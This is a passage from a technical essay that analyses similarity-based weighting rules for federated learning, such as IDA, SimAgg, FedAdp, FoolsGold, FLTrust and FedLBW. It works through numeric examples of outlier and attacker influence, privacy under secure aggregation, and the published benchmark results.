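The text describes a harmonic mean, so the intended formula may be the first factor alone. For positive numbers, a harmonic mean reduces the influence of large values. If the shared model starts at 0 and the five clients have equal amounts of data, the harmonic mean with SimAgg's weights is 1.12, and the ordinary mean with the same weights is 1.65. But the harmonic mean's result also depends on where the model starts, so averaging models is no longer the same as averaging updates. If the shared parameter is 10 and the clients return 11.0, 11.1, 10.9, 11.0 and 16.0, the ordinary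 mean again moves the model by 1.65, while the harmonic mean moves it by 1.47.

A bigger problem arises when clients send values with different signs for the same parameter. If two equally weighted clients send 0.01 and −0.011, the harmonic mean is 0.22, about twenty times the size of either value. Neural networks have many parameters close to zero, and honest clients will often send values with different signs for these. HSimAgg did train working models, so its code presumably differs from both readings of the formula.

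### One step towards the geometric median

Inverse-distance weighting is closely related to the geometric median, which Yeganeh and colleagues mention as close to their approach. The connection is exact when distances are Euclidean and base weights are equal.

To find the geometric median, one looks for the point $v$ at which the total distance $\sum_i\|v-\Delta_i\|$ stops falling. Provided that $v$ doesn't coincide with an update, the gradient is zero there:

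$$\sum_i\frac{v-\Delta_i}{\|v-\Delta_i\|}=0 .$$

Solving for the $v$ in the numerator gives

$$v=\frac{\sum_i \Delta_i/\|v-\Delta_i\|}{\sum_i 1/\|v-\Delta_i\|}.$$

Because $v$ appears on both sides of this equation, Weiszfeld's algorithm starts with a guess for $v$ and repeats the calculation, as RFA does. If the first guess is the uniform average, the first step is the same as inverse-distance weighting.

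In the five-client example, the first step moves the result from 2.0 to 1.30. A second step, with distances measured from 1.30, moves it to 1.09 and reduces the outlier's weight to 1.5%. A server can get closer to the geometric median, which is 1.0, with OpenFL's built-in geometric median option, which takes up to four steps by default.

The connection is looser for the published methods. IDA uses the $\ell_1$ distance, which changes the weights whenever the model has more than one parameter. IDA isn't a step towards the coordinate-wise median either, because that would require separate weights for each parameter. SimAgg takes the step separately for each tensor and then averages the result with FedAvg's.

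A third step shows a weakness of weighting by inverse distance. The reference point is now 1.091, only 0.009 from the client at 1.1, so that client gets 80% of the weight and the result moves only from 1.091 to 1.083.

A coincidence like this can undo the correction in the first step too. Suppose a sixth client sends exactly 2.0. The average of all six is still 2.0, so the new client's distance is zero. With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, it gets more than 99.99% of the similarity weight, and the result goes back from 1.30 to 2.0. Yeganeh and colleagues note that a client whose model equals the average gets a weight of 1, but they don't mention that this protects an outlier elsewhere. Two cooperating attackers could exploit this if one sends an extreme update and the other can predict the average and sends that. Among honest clients, near coincidences are unlikely when the distance covers millions of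 parameters. They are more likely in SimAgg, because some tensors may contain only a few numbers.

### One extreme client

The next two formulas follow from inverse-distance weighting in a few lines, but they are not from the papers on IDA or SimAgg. They assume a uniform average as the reference point and ignore $\epsilon$ and the amount of data.

Suppose $n-1$ clients send the same update and one client's update is a distance $D$ away. The average is $D/n$ from the group and $D(n-1)/n$ from the outlier, so the outlier is $n-1$ times as far away as each of the others. Each of the others therefore gets $n-1$ times its weight. There are $n-1$ of them, so the outlier's weight is

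$$\frac{1}{(n-1)^2+1}.$$

With five clients, this weight is 1/17, or 5.9%, which agrees with the example. With ten clients it is 1.2%, compared with 10% in a uniform average, and with 100 it is about 0.01%, compared with 1%. With two clients, IDA is the same as the uniform average and each client's weight is one half, because both are always equally far from their average.

The distance $D$ has dropped out, so once a client is far enough away for the differences among the others to be negligible, moving further away no longer reduces its weight. Its influence on the average still grows in proportion to $D$, without limit. If the last of the five clients sends 496 instead of 6, the uniform average is 100 and inverse-distance weighting gives 30.1. The medians and Krum return 1.0, while SimAgg, with equal amounts of data, returns 65.

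More steps help without solving the problem. Each step divides the ratio of the outlier's weight to everyone else's by $n-1$, so after $k$ steps the outlier's weight is

$$\frac{1}{(n-1)^{k+1}+1}.$$

With five clients and four steps, the outlier's weight is 1/1,025, so the client at 496 moves the result by about 0.5. But for any fixed number of steps, an attacker can compensate by sending a larger number. The breakdown point is therefore still $1/n$, as for the plain average.

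SimAgg's data term prevents even the weight from becoming small. If all $n$ clients have the same amount of data, an extreme client's weight is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{1}{(n-1)^2+1}+\frac1n\right).$$

With 100 clients, SimAgg gives the outlier a weight of 0.51%, compared with 1% for FedAvg. SimAgg can't reduce the outlier's weight by more than half, however many clients there are.

Limiting the length of each update does bound an outlier's pull. DP-SimAgg clips every client's tensor to a length of at most $C$ before it calculates the weights, and Khan and colleagues prove that replacing one client's tensor can then change the aggregate by at most $4C$, before noise is added. A shorter argument gives $2C$. The aggregate is a weighted average of tensors no longer than $C$, so its length is also at most $C$, and two such aggregates can differ by at most $2C$. With $C=100$, as in their tests, the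 server would shorten 496 to 100, and inverse-distance weighting would return about 6.8. Clipping to a small radius around a good guess of the average is a much tighter limit, and gave 1.1 in the previous section.

An honest client with rare data benefits when its influence has no upper limit. With a median, such a client can have no effect at all, but with inverse-distance weights its influence can still grow with its gradients, as it does with the plain average.

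### Two groups

Outlier clients often have something in common, such as a type of scanner. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the clients send one update and the rest send another, a distance $D$ away. The average is $(1-p)D$ from the first group and $pD$ from the second. Dividing each group's share by its distance gives total weights in the ratio of $p/(1-p)$ to $(1-p)/p$, so the first group's share of the weight is

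$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

Setting $p=1/n$ gives the formula for one extreme client. The distance between the groups again makes no difference. The table also shows the share in SimAgg if all clients have the same amount of data, and the share after a second step of inverse-distance weighting.

| Group's share of the clients | Inverse distance | SimAgg | Inverse distance, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
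| 10% | 1% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 6% | 13% | 2% |
| 40% | 31% | 35% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% | 65% | 77% |
| 80% | 94% | 87% | 98% |

The rule therefore favours whichever group is larger. This is useful when the smaller group has faulty labels. If the smaller group is honest hospitals with unusual patients, the rule removes most of their influence. If 60% of the clients share the same fault, it increases the influence of those faulty clients. Yeganeh and colleagues acknowledge the condition when they write that clients can rule out unusual models if most of them are fairly well aligned. Elsewhere they treat poisoned and out-of-distribution models as the same thing, which is safe only if no honest client has rare data.

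Inverse-distance weighting favors the majority less strongly than a median does. In the earlier example with six clients at +1 and five at −1, both medians and Krum return +1, although the true mean is 0.09. Inverse-distance weighting gives the five clients at −1 41% of the weight and returns 0.18. But because it lets a minority keep much of its weight, a few bad clients can move the result without limit.

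Linardos, Pati and colleagues (2025), in *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024*, criticise SimAgg for assuming that clients' models are similar to the average, which they consider often wrong for medical images from different sites. They add that the method risks overlooking smaller institutions. The formula supports the first point, but SimAgg gives a small institution with typical data more weight than FedAvg does. If such an institution has 4 of the 228 patients in a round of six clients, FedAvg gives it 1.8% of the weight. If it is also about as far from the average as the others, its similarity weight is about one sixth, so SimAgg gives it 9%. The institutions at risk are those with unusual updates, which may include small ones if their updates are noisy.

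Which group is larger can also change from round to round. Section 3 considered 33 institutions, ten of which diverge from the rest in the same way, with six taking part in each round. Suppose again that the ten send 6 and the others send 1:

| Divergent clients among the six | Share of rounds | Uniform average | Inverse distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 30% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.7 | 2.0 |
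| 3 | 19% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5% | 4.3 | 5.0 |

In the remaining rounds, about one in 180, five or six clients are divergent. Inverse-distance weighting moves the result closer to 1 in most rounds but closer to 6 when the divergent clients are the majority. Small rounds weaken the rule: averaged over all rounds, divergent clients get 22% of the weight, compared with 16% if all 33 institutions took part every time.

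Both formulas describe extreme cases in which clients in the same group send identical updates. Real updates also differ randomly, and these differences add up over many parameters. Suppose one of five clients is 5 away from the others in some direction, and every client's update also has an independent random component. If these components have a typical length of 1, the outlier's weight is about 7.6%, close to the 5.9% in the formula. If their typical length is 10, all five clients are almost equally far from the average, and the outlier's weight is about 18.7%. Similarity weighting may therefore be almost the same as uniform averaging when clients train on small, noisy batches.

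### A different objective

When the weighting reduces the influence of the same clients in every round, training leads to a different model. Suppose eight clients have their optimum at 0 and two have theirs at 10, and each client's loss is half the squared distance between its optimum and the model $\theta$. If all clients do the same local work, moving the model changes all their updates by the same amount, so the distances between the updates stay the same, and so do the weights. The two clients at 10 together have 1/17 of the weight in every round instead of 1/5.

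Training therefore minimises

$$\tfrac{16}{17}F_0(\theta)+\tfrac{1}{17}F_{10}(\theta)\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \tfrac{8}{10}F_0(\theta)+\tfrac{2}{10}F_{10}(\theta),$$

where $F_0$ and $F_{10}$ are the losses of a client in each group. The model settles at 0.59 instead of 2. For the eight clients, the loss falls from 2 to 0.17, and for the other two it rises from 32 to 44.3. The average over all ten rises from 8 to 9. As with the ten clinics, whether this is an improvement depends on whether the two clients' data are correct.

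With other losses, the distances change as the model's parameters change. The weights then change too, so no fixed set of client weights describes what the server is minimising throughout training.

Inverse-distance weighting can also correct an error that has nothing to do with unusual data. In the earlier example, where the tenth client took nine local steps per round and the others took one, FedAvg settled at 5 instead of the intended 1. Inverse-distance weighting reduces the tenth client's relative weight by a further factor of nine, which exactly cancels the effect of its nine steps, so the model settles at 1. This is a coincidence, because the weights depend only on distance and the rule makes the same adjustment whether or not there is an error. If all ten clients take the same number of steps, FedAvg settles at 1 and inverse-distance weighting settles at 0.12.

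If one model can fit every client perfectly, the change of objective does no lasting harm, because that model is optimal under any set of weights. Before training reaches that model, though, a client with rare data may have the longest updates because the current model still fits its data badly. Giving that client a lower weight then slows down learning from the rare data.

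## Other measures of similarity and other points of comparison

IDA and SimAgg measure how far a client's parameters are from the round's average and use the inverse of that distance to set the client's weight. Some other methods instead compare the direction of updates, the labels in clients' data or the predictions of their models. Some compare each client with every other client individually, or with an update that the server computes itself, rather than with the average. Methods also differ in how sharply a low score reduces a client's weight. These choices determine which honest clients lose influence and how much the server has to know about each client.

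### Distance and direction

The most common alternative to distance is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two updates:

$$\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)=\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_j\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two clients' updates is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

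Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can rank clients differently. Suppose client A sends the update (1, 1), B sends (3, 3) and C sends (1, −1). C is closer to A than B is, at a distance of 2 rather than 2.83, even though C moves the second parameter the opposite way. Cosine similarity ranks B as more similar to A, with a value of 1 compared with 0 for C.

A longer update in the same direction may only mean that a client took more local steps or used a higher learning rate. *Similarity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Environments* (A V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a cosine measure for this reason. But a client's effect on the average also depends on the length of its update. The five clients that sent 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 6.0 all have a cosine of 1 with their average, so weighting by cosine gives the plain average, 2.0. If the last client sends 496 instead,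 the result is 100. A server that relies on cosines therefore needs some other limit on length. If it rescales every update to length 1, cosine and distance rank clients identically, because the squared distance between two updates is then $2-2\cos$.

Cosine similarity also penalizes short updates. If the model already fits a client's data well, the client's update is mostly random noise and can point in any direction. Such an update may be close to the average update in distance and still have a cosine near zero with it.

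It matters, too, whether the server compares updates or whole models. Suppose the shared model's parameters form a vector of length 100, and two clients each move it by 1, in opposite directions and at right angles to that vector. The cosine between their updates is −1, but the cosine between their models is 0.9998. If updates are $r$ times as long as the model, the figure is

$$\frac{1-r^2}{1+r^2},$$

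which is still 0.98 at $r=0.1$. Clients that start a round from the same model keep most of it in common, and that common part hides their disagreement. Distances don't have this problem, because the common part cancels when the server subtracts one model from another.

### The angle to the average

Wu and Wang (2020), in *Fast-Convergent Federated Learning with Adaptive Weighting*, proposed FedAdp, which keeps the average as its reference point but looks only at direction. The server measures the angle $\theta_k$, in radians, between client $k$'s update and the size-weighted average update. It smooths the angle over the rounds so far and gives the client a weight proportional to

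$$n_k\,e^{f(\theta_k)},\qquad f(\theta)=5\left(1-e^{-e^{-5(\theta-1)}}\right).$$

The exponential factor barely changes at small angles and then falls steeply:

| Angle to the average | 0° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 148 | 148 | 113 | 15 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Suppose nine clients of equal size send the same update and a tenth sends one of the same length at right angles to it. The tenth update is 84° from the average, and in the first round FedAdp gives it 0.12% of the weight. Inverse-distance weighting gives it 1.2%, and a uniform average gives it 10%. If the tenth client holds the only examples of some class, the model will learn very little about that class.

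Wu and Wang report that FedAdp reached a target accuracy in up to 54.1% fewer rounds than FedAvg on MNIST and up to 45.4% fewer on Fashion-MNIST. Reaching the target in fewer rounds doesn't necessarily mean that every client gets a better final model.

A more recent method uses the cosine far more gently. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FedeCouple*, object that size weights reward large datasets even when these contain duplicates or poor data. Their server first computes the size-weighted average model $\bar w$ and then averages again with weights

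$$\frac{\cos(w_k,\bar w)}{\sum_j\cos(w_j,\bar w)}.$$

Comparing each client with one average also takes much less computation than comparing every pair. However, $w_k$ is the client's whole model, not just its update. In the example with ten clients, if updates are a tenth as long as the model, the client whose update is at right angles to the others keeps 9.9% of the weight. The rule is then almost a uniform average, and its main effect is to remove the weighting by dataset size.

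FedeCouple's clients don't start each round from exactly the same model, because each keeps its own final layer. But that layer has only about 1% of the parameters in the ten-class models, and clients replace all the other parameters with the shared ones before training. The final layer would need unusually large values to make much difference.

The results don't show how much the cosine weights contribute. On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=0.1$, FedeCouple reached 90.1%, compared with 87.0% for FedAvg with local fine-tuning, but these are accuracies of personalised models on each client's own kind of data. Yang and colleagues also switched four components on and off, including data augmentation and two changes to local training, but not the weighting rule. Together, the four components raised accuracy from 71.3% to 83.4% in another CIFAR-10 test.

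### Agreement with other clients

A client can also earn weight by agreeing with other clients individually. In SAPE-FL, the method that A V and colleagues propose, each client receives other clients' models and runs them on its own data. Its similarity to client $j$ is

$$S_{kj}=\delta\,\max\!\bigl(0,\cos(f_k,f_j)\bigr)+(1-\delta)\,\max\!\bigl(0,\cos(w_k,w_j)\bigr),$$

where $f_k$ and $f_j$ are the two models' outputs on client $k$'s data, $w_k$ and $w_j$ are their parameters, and $\delta$ is 0.5 in the tests. The client adds up its similarities to all its peers and sends the total to the server, which weights its update in proportion. If every total is zero, the server skips the update for that round.

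Two networks may have quite different parameters and still make the same predictions. A V and colleagues want such clients to count as similar, so they compare outputs as well as parameters. They keep the parameter term mainly for early rounds, when predictions are unreliable.

This kind of weighting favours the majority in much the same way as inverse-distance weighting. Suppose a fifth of the clients form one group and the rest form another, with similarity 1 within each group and 0 between them. If each client also counts its similarity to itself, the smaller group gets 6% of the weight, the same share as under inverse-distance weighting. But the parameter term compares whole models, so it may be close to 1 for every pair of clients. Similarity between the groups then can't fall below about 0.5, and the smaller group gets at least 14% of the weight.

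Models are more likely to disagree about difficult images, so a client with such images is at a disadvantage even if its labels are correct. A client with only easy images may get a high score simply because every model classifies them correctly.

In tests with $\alpha=0.3$ and 100 clients, 70 of them taking part in each round, SAPE-FL had the best accuracy on six of eight datasets. On CIFAR-10 it reached 82.1%, compared with 81.0% for the best competitor and 79.2% for FedAvg. The models tested are personalised, as with FedeCouple. Each client also trains towards an average of its most similar peers, so the gain could come entirely from that step and not from the server's weights.

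FoolsGold reverses the usual preference and gives less weight to clients that are too much alike. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed it in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) as a defence against one attacker who controls many clients. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds to get a history $H_k$, and finds the client's highest cosine similarity with any other history. The weight starts from

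$$1-\max_{j\ne k}\cos(H_k,H_j).$$

The server then rescales these values so that the most distinctive client gets 1, and pushes the others towards 0 or 1. It also reduces the penalty for honest clients that happen to resemble an attacker.

The method assumes that honest clients have different data, so their histories diverge, while an attacker's clients serve the same goal and so move the model the same way. The other methods in this section mostly assume the opposite, that honest clients agree and bad ones stand out. Either assumption can hold, depending on the federation. Near-identical histories are suspicious among phones with non-IID data but expected among hospitals that use the same scanner and treat similar patients.

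In Fung and colleagues' tests, FoolsGold worked even when the attacker's clients outnumbered the honest ones, but it failed against a single malicious client because there was no other malicious client for it to resemble. In the earlier MNIST test where five clients copied one honest client, all six would have the same history and a similarity of 1, so FoolsGold would remove all six, including the honest one.

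### Reference points that the server computes

If bad clients can form a majority, neither the average nor agreement with peers is a safe reference. *FLTrust*, discussed earlier for its trusted examples, avoids this by training on those examples to obtain the server's own update $\Delta_0$. It gives client $k$ a trust score $t_k$ and rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$:

$$t_k=\max\bigl(0,\cos(\Delta_k,\Delta_0)\bigr),\qquad
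\Delta=\frac{1}{\sum_k t_k}\sum_k t_k\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k .$$

The result is a weighted average of vectors that all have the same length, so it can't be longer than $\Delta_0$. If the server's update in the five-client example is 1.0, the rule returns 1.0 whether the last client sends 6 or 496. In the original tests, the rule matched the accuracy of FedAvg without attacks, even when 40% to 60% of the clients were malicious and had adapted their attack to the defence.

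An honest client that the trusted set doesn't represent can lose all its weight. In the example of the ten clinics, if the trusted patients all have a value of 0 and the model is at $\theta=1$, the server's update would lower $\theta$ and the tenth clinic's would raise it, so the tenth clinic's score is zero. Rescaling also removes the extra influence that a client with rare data gets from its longer updates.

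Kundroo, Singh and Kim (2026), in *FedLBW*, use the server's data to test models instead of training one. The server measures the loss $\mathcal L_k$ of each client's model on a small validation set and gives the client the weight

$$\frac{1/\mathcal L_k}{\sum_j 1/\mathcal L_j}.$$

Losses of 0.5, 1 and 2 lead to weights of 57%, 29% and 14%. For CIFAR-10, the validation set had 100 images of each class. There were 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and each result is an average over three runs:

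| $\alpha$ | FedAvg | FedNova | FedLBW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.97% | 52.68% | 58.63% |
| 0.3 | 67.60% | 70.09% | 72.20% |
| 0.6 | 75.74% | 75.05% | 77.25% |

The gain over FedAvg is largest when clients differ most. Kundroo and colleagues attribute this to the lower weight given to clients with only one or two classes, whose models do badly on the balanced validation set. Giving these clients less weight would help if they mainly add bias. But a client that has only examples of a rare class would score just as badly, and its data may be the most useful to the shared model.

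Another explanation is that FedLBW also stops weighting clients by the size of their datasets, which ranged from 14 to 1,409 images at $\alpha=0.1$. Kundroo and colleagues didn't test a uniform average, which would have separated the effect of dropping the size weights from the effect of FedLBW's own weights.

A further experiment makes explanations of this sort harder to dismiss. At $\alpha=0.3$, the validation images were replaced with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers unrelated to the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. The new ranking of clients by loss had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the original. Yet accuracy was 70.0%, so about half of the 4.6-point gain over FedAvg remained. Loss on house numbers can't have measured which clients were good at CIFAR-10. The remaining gain may come from more even weights, or from giving less weight to overconfident models, which tend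 to have high losses on any unfamiliar images. The estimate of half is rough, because with the original validation images the standard deviation over three runs was 2.5 points for FedAvg and 1.4 for FedLBW.

When the validation images came from CIFAR-10, their exact mix hardly mattered. Even a set with a very uneven mix of classes gave 72.3%.

FedLBW's advantage over FedAvg was also larger when fewer clients took part. With 20 clients at $\alpha=0.1$, it was 8.6 points when half of them took part in each round and 2.8 points when all did. This fits the earlier point that a small sample of clients can be unrepresentative. FedAvg averages the sample as it is, while a fixed validation set can partly correct for an unusual one.

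### Labels and the data themselves

The server can also judge a client by its data before any training takes place. *FedDisco* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares each client's label frequencies with those of the whole federation, which it takes to be uniform in practice. If $d_k$ is the distance between the two distributions, the client's weight is proportional to

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{n_k}{n}-a\,d_k+b\right),$$

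where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Suppose there are ten clients of equal size and ten classes, with $a=b=0.1$ and Euclidean distance. A client with equal numbers of every class then gets 1.9 times the weight of a client with a single class. Ye and colleagues found that this improved FedAvg and several other methods to which they added it.

FedDkw follows a similar idea, measuring how far a client's distribution diverges from the global one. In Kundroo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it reached 55.95% at $\alpha=0.1$, five points above FedAvg but below FedLBW. At $\alpha=0.6$, where most clients had a more balanced mix, it was no better than FedAvg.

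Noise in training doesn't affect label frequencies, but comparing them misses any difference between clients that doesn't change the proportions of labels. Two hospitals with the same proportion of tumours look identical even if their scanners are very different or one has assigned the right number of labels to the wrong patients. The comparison also always makes an honest specialist clinic look unusual.

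Pramanik, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026), in *FEDDAG*, combine information about the data with information about gradients. They use it to group clients into several models, but the comparison also bears on weighting. For the data part, each client summarises its examples of each class by a few principal vectors, the directions that capture most of the variation among them. The server measures the smallest angle between two clients' vectors for the same class and averages over classes, with an adjustment for differences in class size. For the gradient part, each client trains alone for two rounds and sends 1% to 2% of the entries of its update, and the server measures the angles between these. The final dissimilarity is

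$$A_{ij}=w_i\,G_{ij}+(1-w_i)\,V_{ij},$$

where $G_{ij}$ comes from gradients, $V_{ij}$ comes from the data, and the server learns the mixing weight $w_i$.

The gradient part works only if all clients start from the same model and send the same entries. If two identical clients each chose 1% of the entries independently, they would have few entries in common, and their expected cosine would be about 0.01.

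Pramanik and colleagues compare their method with PACFL, which groups clients by data alone, and with CFL and IFCA, which they class as gradient-based. The last column of the table is a version of FedDAG without its additional sharing between groups:

| Test | PACFL (data) | CFL (gradients) | IFCA (gradients) | FedDAG (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, different labels and amounts | 86.9% | 68.7% | 86.6% | 88.7% |
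| CIFAR-100, different labels and amounts | 66.1% | 57.4% | 69.1% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-10, same images labelled differently | 59.8% | 61.5% | 64.6% | 67.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, same images labelled differently | 78.4% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 86.0% |

PACFL did well when clients had different classes, but worse than both gradient methods when some clients used a different labelling rule. This is because PACFL compares images without their labels, so clients that label the same images differently appear similar. But their gradients differ, because the loss depends on the labels. FedDAG's data measure can also detect the difference, because it compares images class by class.

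The methods in the table differ in more than whether they use data or gradients. For example, IFCA reassigns clients in every round and requires the number of groups in advance, while FedDAG groups them once and determines the number automatically. Still, the reversal between the two kinds of test is to be expected given what each method measures, and it suggests that no single measure detects every kind of heterogeneity.

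### Internal activations

*FedOUI* scores each client by the activations inside its model. The client runs 32 of its own examples through the model and counts how many switch on each of the 128 units in the last hidden layer. For each unit, it divides the smaller of the "on" and "off" counts by 16, then averages the results over all units to get the score. The score ranges from 0, when every unit responds the same way to all 32 examples, to 1, when every unit is on for exactly half of them.

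The server fits a bell-like curve, a Beta distribution, to the scores of the round. If $F(o_k)$ is the fraction of the curve below client $k$'s score $o_k$, the client's weight is proportional to

$$n_k\bigl(\varepsilon+2\min\{F(o_k),\,1-F(o_k)\}\bigr),$$

with $\varepsilon=0.001$. A client in the middle of the curve keeps its full size weight, and a client at the fifth percentile keeps about a tenth of it.

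The rule lowers the weight of clients with scores at either extreme, including a client whose examples are unusually varied. A client with a single class may also have an extreme score, because its examples are so similar that many units respond to all of them in the same way. The server fits a new curve in each round, so the rule reduces some client's weight even when the clients hardly differ. A client one standard deviation from the centre keeps about a third of its size weight, however small that standard deviation is.

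The evidence for FedOUI is weak. With five of 20 clients per round and $\alpha=0.1$ on CIFAR-10, its final accuracy was 23.4%, compared with 21.6% for FedAvg, but FedOUI's standard deviation over three runs was 6.3 points. When some clients were noisy, FedOUI finished at 23.1% and FedAvg at 27.3%. The models were poor whichever weighting rule was used, since guessing would give 10% and the clients had only 3,000 training images in total.

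### What the server must see

Updates can reveal information about the data used to compute them, so some federations use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates and shows the server only their sum. In the basic version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients have updates of 3 and 5 and their random number is 7, the server receives 10 and −2. It can infer little from either number alone, but their sum is still 8.

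The server can't compute a similarity score from an individual update that is masked. It can still compute a weighted average if each client multiplies its update by its own weight before masking it, and also sends the masked weight. The server then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the sum of the weights. This works for FedAvg because each client can count its own examples. It works for the other methods only if each client can compute its own weight.

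| Method | What the server sees in the standard version | Can a client compute its own weight? |
|---|---|---|
| FedAdp | Each update | Yes, once it has received the average |
| FedeCouple | Each model | Yes, once it has received the average |
| SAPE-FL | Each model, update and agreement score | Yes, but only by seeing other clients' models |
| FoolsGold | Each client's updates over all rounds | No, it needs the other clients' histories |
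| FLTrust | Each update | Yes, if the server publishes its own update |
| FedLBW | Each model | Yes, if the server publishes its validation set |
| FedDisco | Label frequencies, or their distance from the reference | Yes, from its own labels and the total number of examples |
| FedOUI | Each update and one activation score | Yes, once it has received the fitted curve |
| FedDAG | Principal vectors, class counts and part of each update | No, it needs the other clients' data |

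FedAdp and FedeCouple therefore need two secure sums per round, the first to find the average and the second to apply the weights. FedAdp's clients must also store their earlier angles, so the method, like SCAFFOLD, suits institutions better than phones. FedOUI needs only the mean and variance of the scores to fit its curve, and secure sums can provide both.

Agreement with peers is easier to compute privately than it looks if the score is a plain cosine between updates. Let $u_k=\Delta_k/\|\Delta_k\|$ be client $k$'s update, rescaled to length 1. Then

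$$\sum_j\cos(\Delta_k,\Delta_j)=u_k\cdot\sum_j u_j ,$$

so the client needs only the sum of the rescaled updates and not each one. SAPE-FL can't use this shortcut, because it replaces negative cosines with zero and also compares predictions. Its clients have to see one another's models, which may be harder for hospitals to accept than showing them to a single server.

FedDAG's principal vectors could expose clients' data. Pramanik and colleagues point out that these vectors are combinations of examples, not the examples themselves. But if a client has only one image of a class, its principal vector for that class is that image, apart from its overall scale, so the risk is greatest for rare cases. They suggest secure aggregation as one possible protection, but this would give the server only a sum, not the angles between individual clients. Homomorphic encryption, which they also suggest,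 lets a server calculate with encrypted values and could in principle provide the angles, but it needs more computation.

Letting clients compute their own weights also means trusting them. A selfish or malicious client can claim a perfect score, and masking lets it send 496 without the server noticing. SAPE-FL and FedOUI have part of this weakness even without secure aggregation, because their clients report their own scores. A federation can therefore combine hidden updates with similarity weights fairly easily if it only has to handle differences between honest clients. To protect against attackers as well, the server must see individual updates or clients must prove cryptographically that they followed the rules.

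## Tests of similarity weighting against plain averages

Researchers usually test similarity weighting against FedAvg. When clients differ in size, this comparison usually tests two changes, because most similarity rules also drop or weaken the size weights. In the five-client example with half of the data on the client at 6.0, FedAvg returns 3.5 and IDA returns 1.3. The uniform average returns 2.0, so 1.5 of the 2.2 difference comes from ignoring size and 0.7 from measuring distance. A gain over FedAvg in a real test may split similarly, but researchers need to test a uniform average too to find out. Tests may also differ in which clients take part, how long they train and at what learning rate.

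### IDA's experiments

Yeganeh and colleagues tested IDA on CIFAR-10, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and on photographs of skin lesions. They trained for 5,000 rounds and measured accuracy on the clients' combined test images. In the main tests, all clients had the same or similar numbers of examples, so FedAvg was close to a uniform average. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Classes per client | Clients per round | FedAvg | IDA |
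|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 of 10 | 63.2% | 64.4% |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 3 of 10 | 19.7% | 76.1% |
| 5 | 5 of 10 | 83.1% | 83.6% |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 80.9% | 83.8% |
| 10 (IID) | 10 of 10 | 87.8% | 89.5% |

Most of the gains are small and could be partly chance. In the IID row, clients have equal amounts of similar data and are all about equally far from the average, so IDA's weights should be almost equal and the two rules should give almost the same results. Their results still differ by 1.7 points. Yeganeh and colleagues give one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so a difference of one or two points elsewhere in the table is weak evidence that either rule is better. On Fashion-MNIST, IDA's advantage ranged from −0.01 to 1.41 points.

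The exception is FedAvg's collapse to 19.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. It happened with five classes per client but not on the harder split with three. Size weights are also an unlikely cause if the clients really were similar in size. The network had no normalisation layers, which may have made training fragile, so one unlucky run is a plausible explanation.

In a test on Fashion-MNIST with 1,000 clients, each with up to 500 images from three classes, FedAvg also collapsed when 1% of the clients took part in each round, but it kept learning when 5% did. IDA was stable in both cases, and so was the version of IDA that multiplies its weights by the size weights. That version still favours large clients, so weighting by distance may have helped here.

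Another test by Yeganeh and colleagues increased the influence of clients on which the model performed poorly. They trained ten clients on CIFAR-10, doubled the data of the three with the lowest accuracy, and trained again. If all ten had started with equal amounts of data, the three clients' combined weight in FedAvg would have risen from 30% to 46%. FedAvg collapsed at the start of the second training, and Yeganeh and colleagues credit IDA with keeping the model learning. But a uniform average would have kept the three clients at 30% without measuring any distance. The three clients' data were also not necessarily bad. Like the other clients, each held ordinary images from three classes, and their classes may just have been hard to tell apart.

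The skin-lesion test is the only medical one. The collection, HAM10K, has 10,015 images in seven classes, and clients received random amounts.

| Classes per client | Overall accuracy, FedAvg | Overall accuracy, IDA | Average over clients, FedAvg | Average over clients, IDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.7% | 69.2% | 60.5% | 61.2% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 61.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| All (IID) | 63.5% | 63.7% | 52.9% | 57.4% |

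Two thirds of the images show ordinary moles. If the test images had the same mix, a model that always predicted "mole" would have been right 67% of the time, more often than four of these six models. Overall accuracy was about the same for both rules, but IDA's accuracy was higher when averaged over clients and varied less between them. Yeganeh and colleagues see this as better generalisation. It could also come from dropping the size weights, since an average over clients and a uniform average both count small and large clients equally. They didn't include the uniform average in this test.

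### The uniform average as a control

Another experiment, the most informative in the paper, did include it. Each client had three classes, and 30% of the clients took part in each round.

| Test | Uniform average | FedAvg | IDA | IDA multiplied by size weights | IDA multiplied by inverse training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 clients | 87.47% | 86.23% | 87.64% | 86.67% | 88.33% |
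| CIFAR-10, 10 clients | 65.82% | 63.20% | 64.36% | 67.29% | 64.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 clients | 84.80% | 22.84% | 83.98% | 82.14% | 85.23% |

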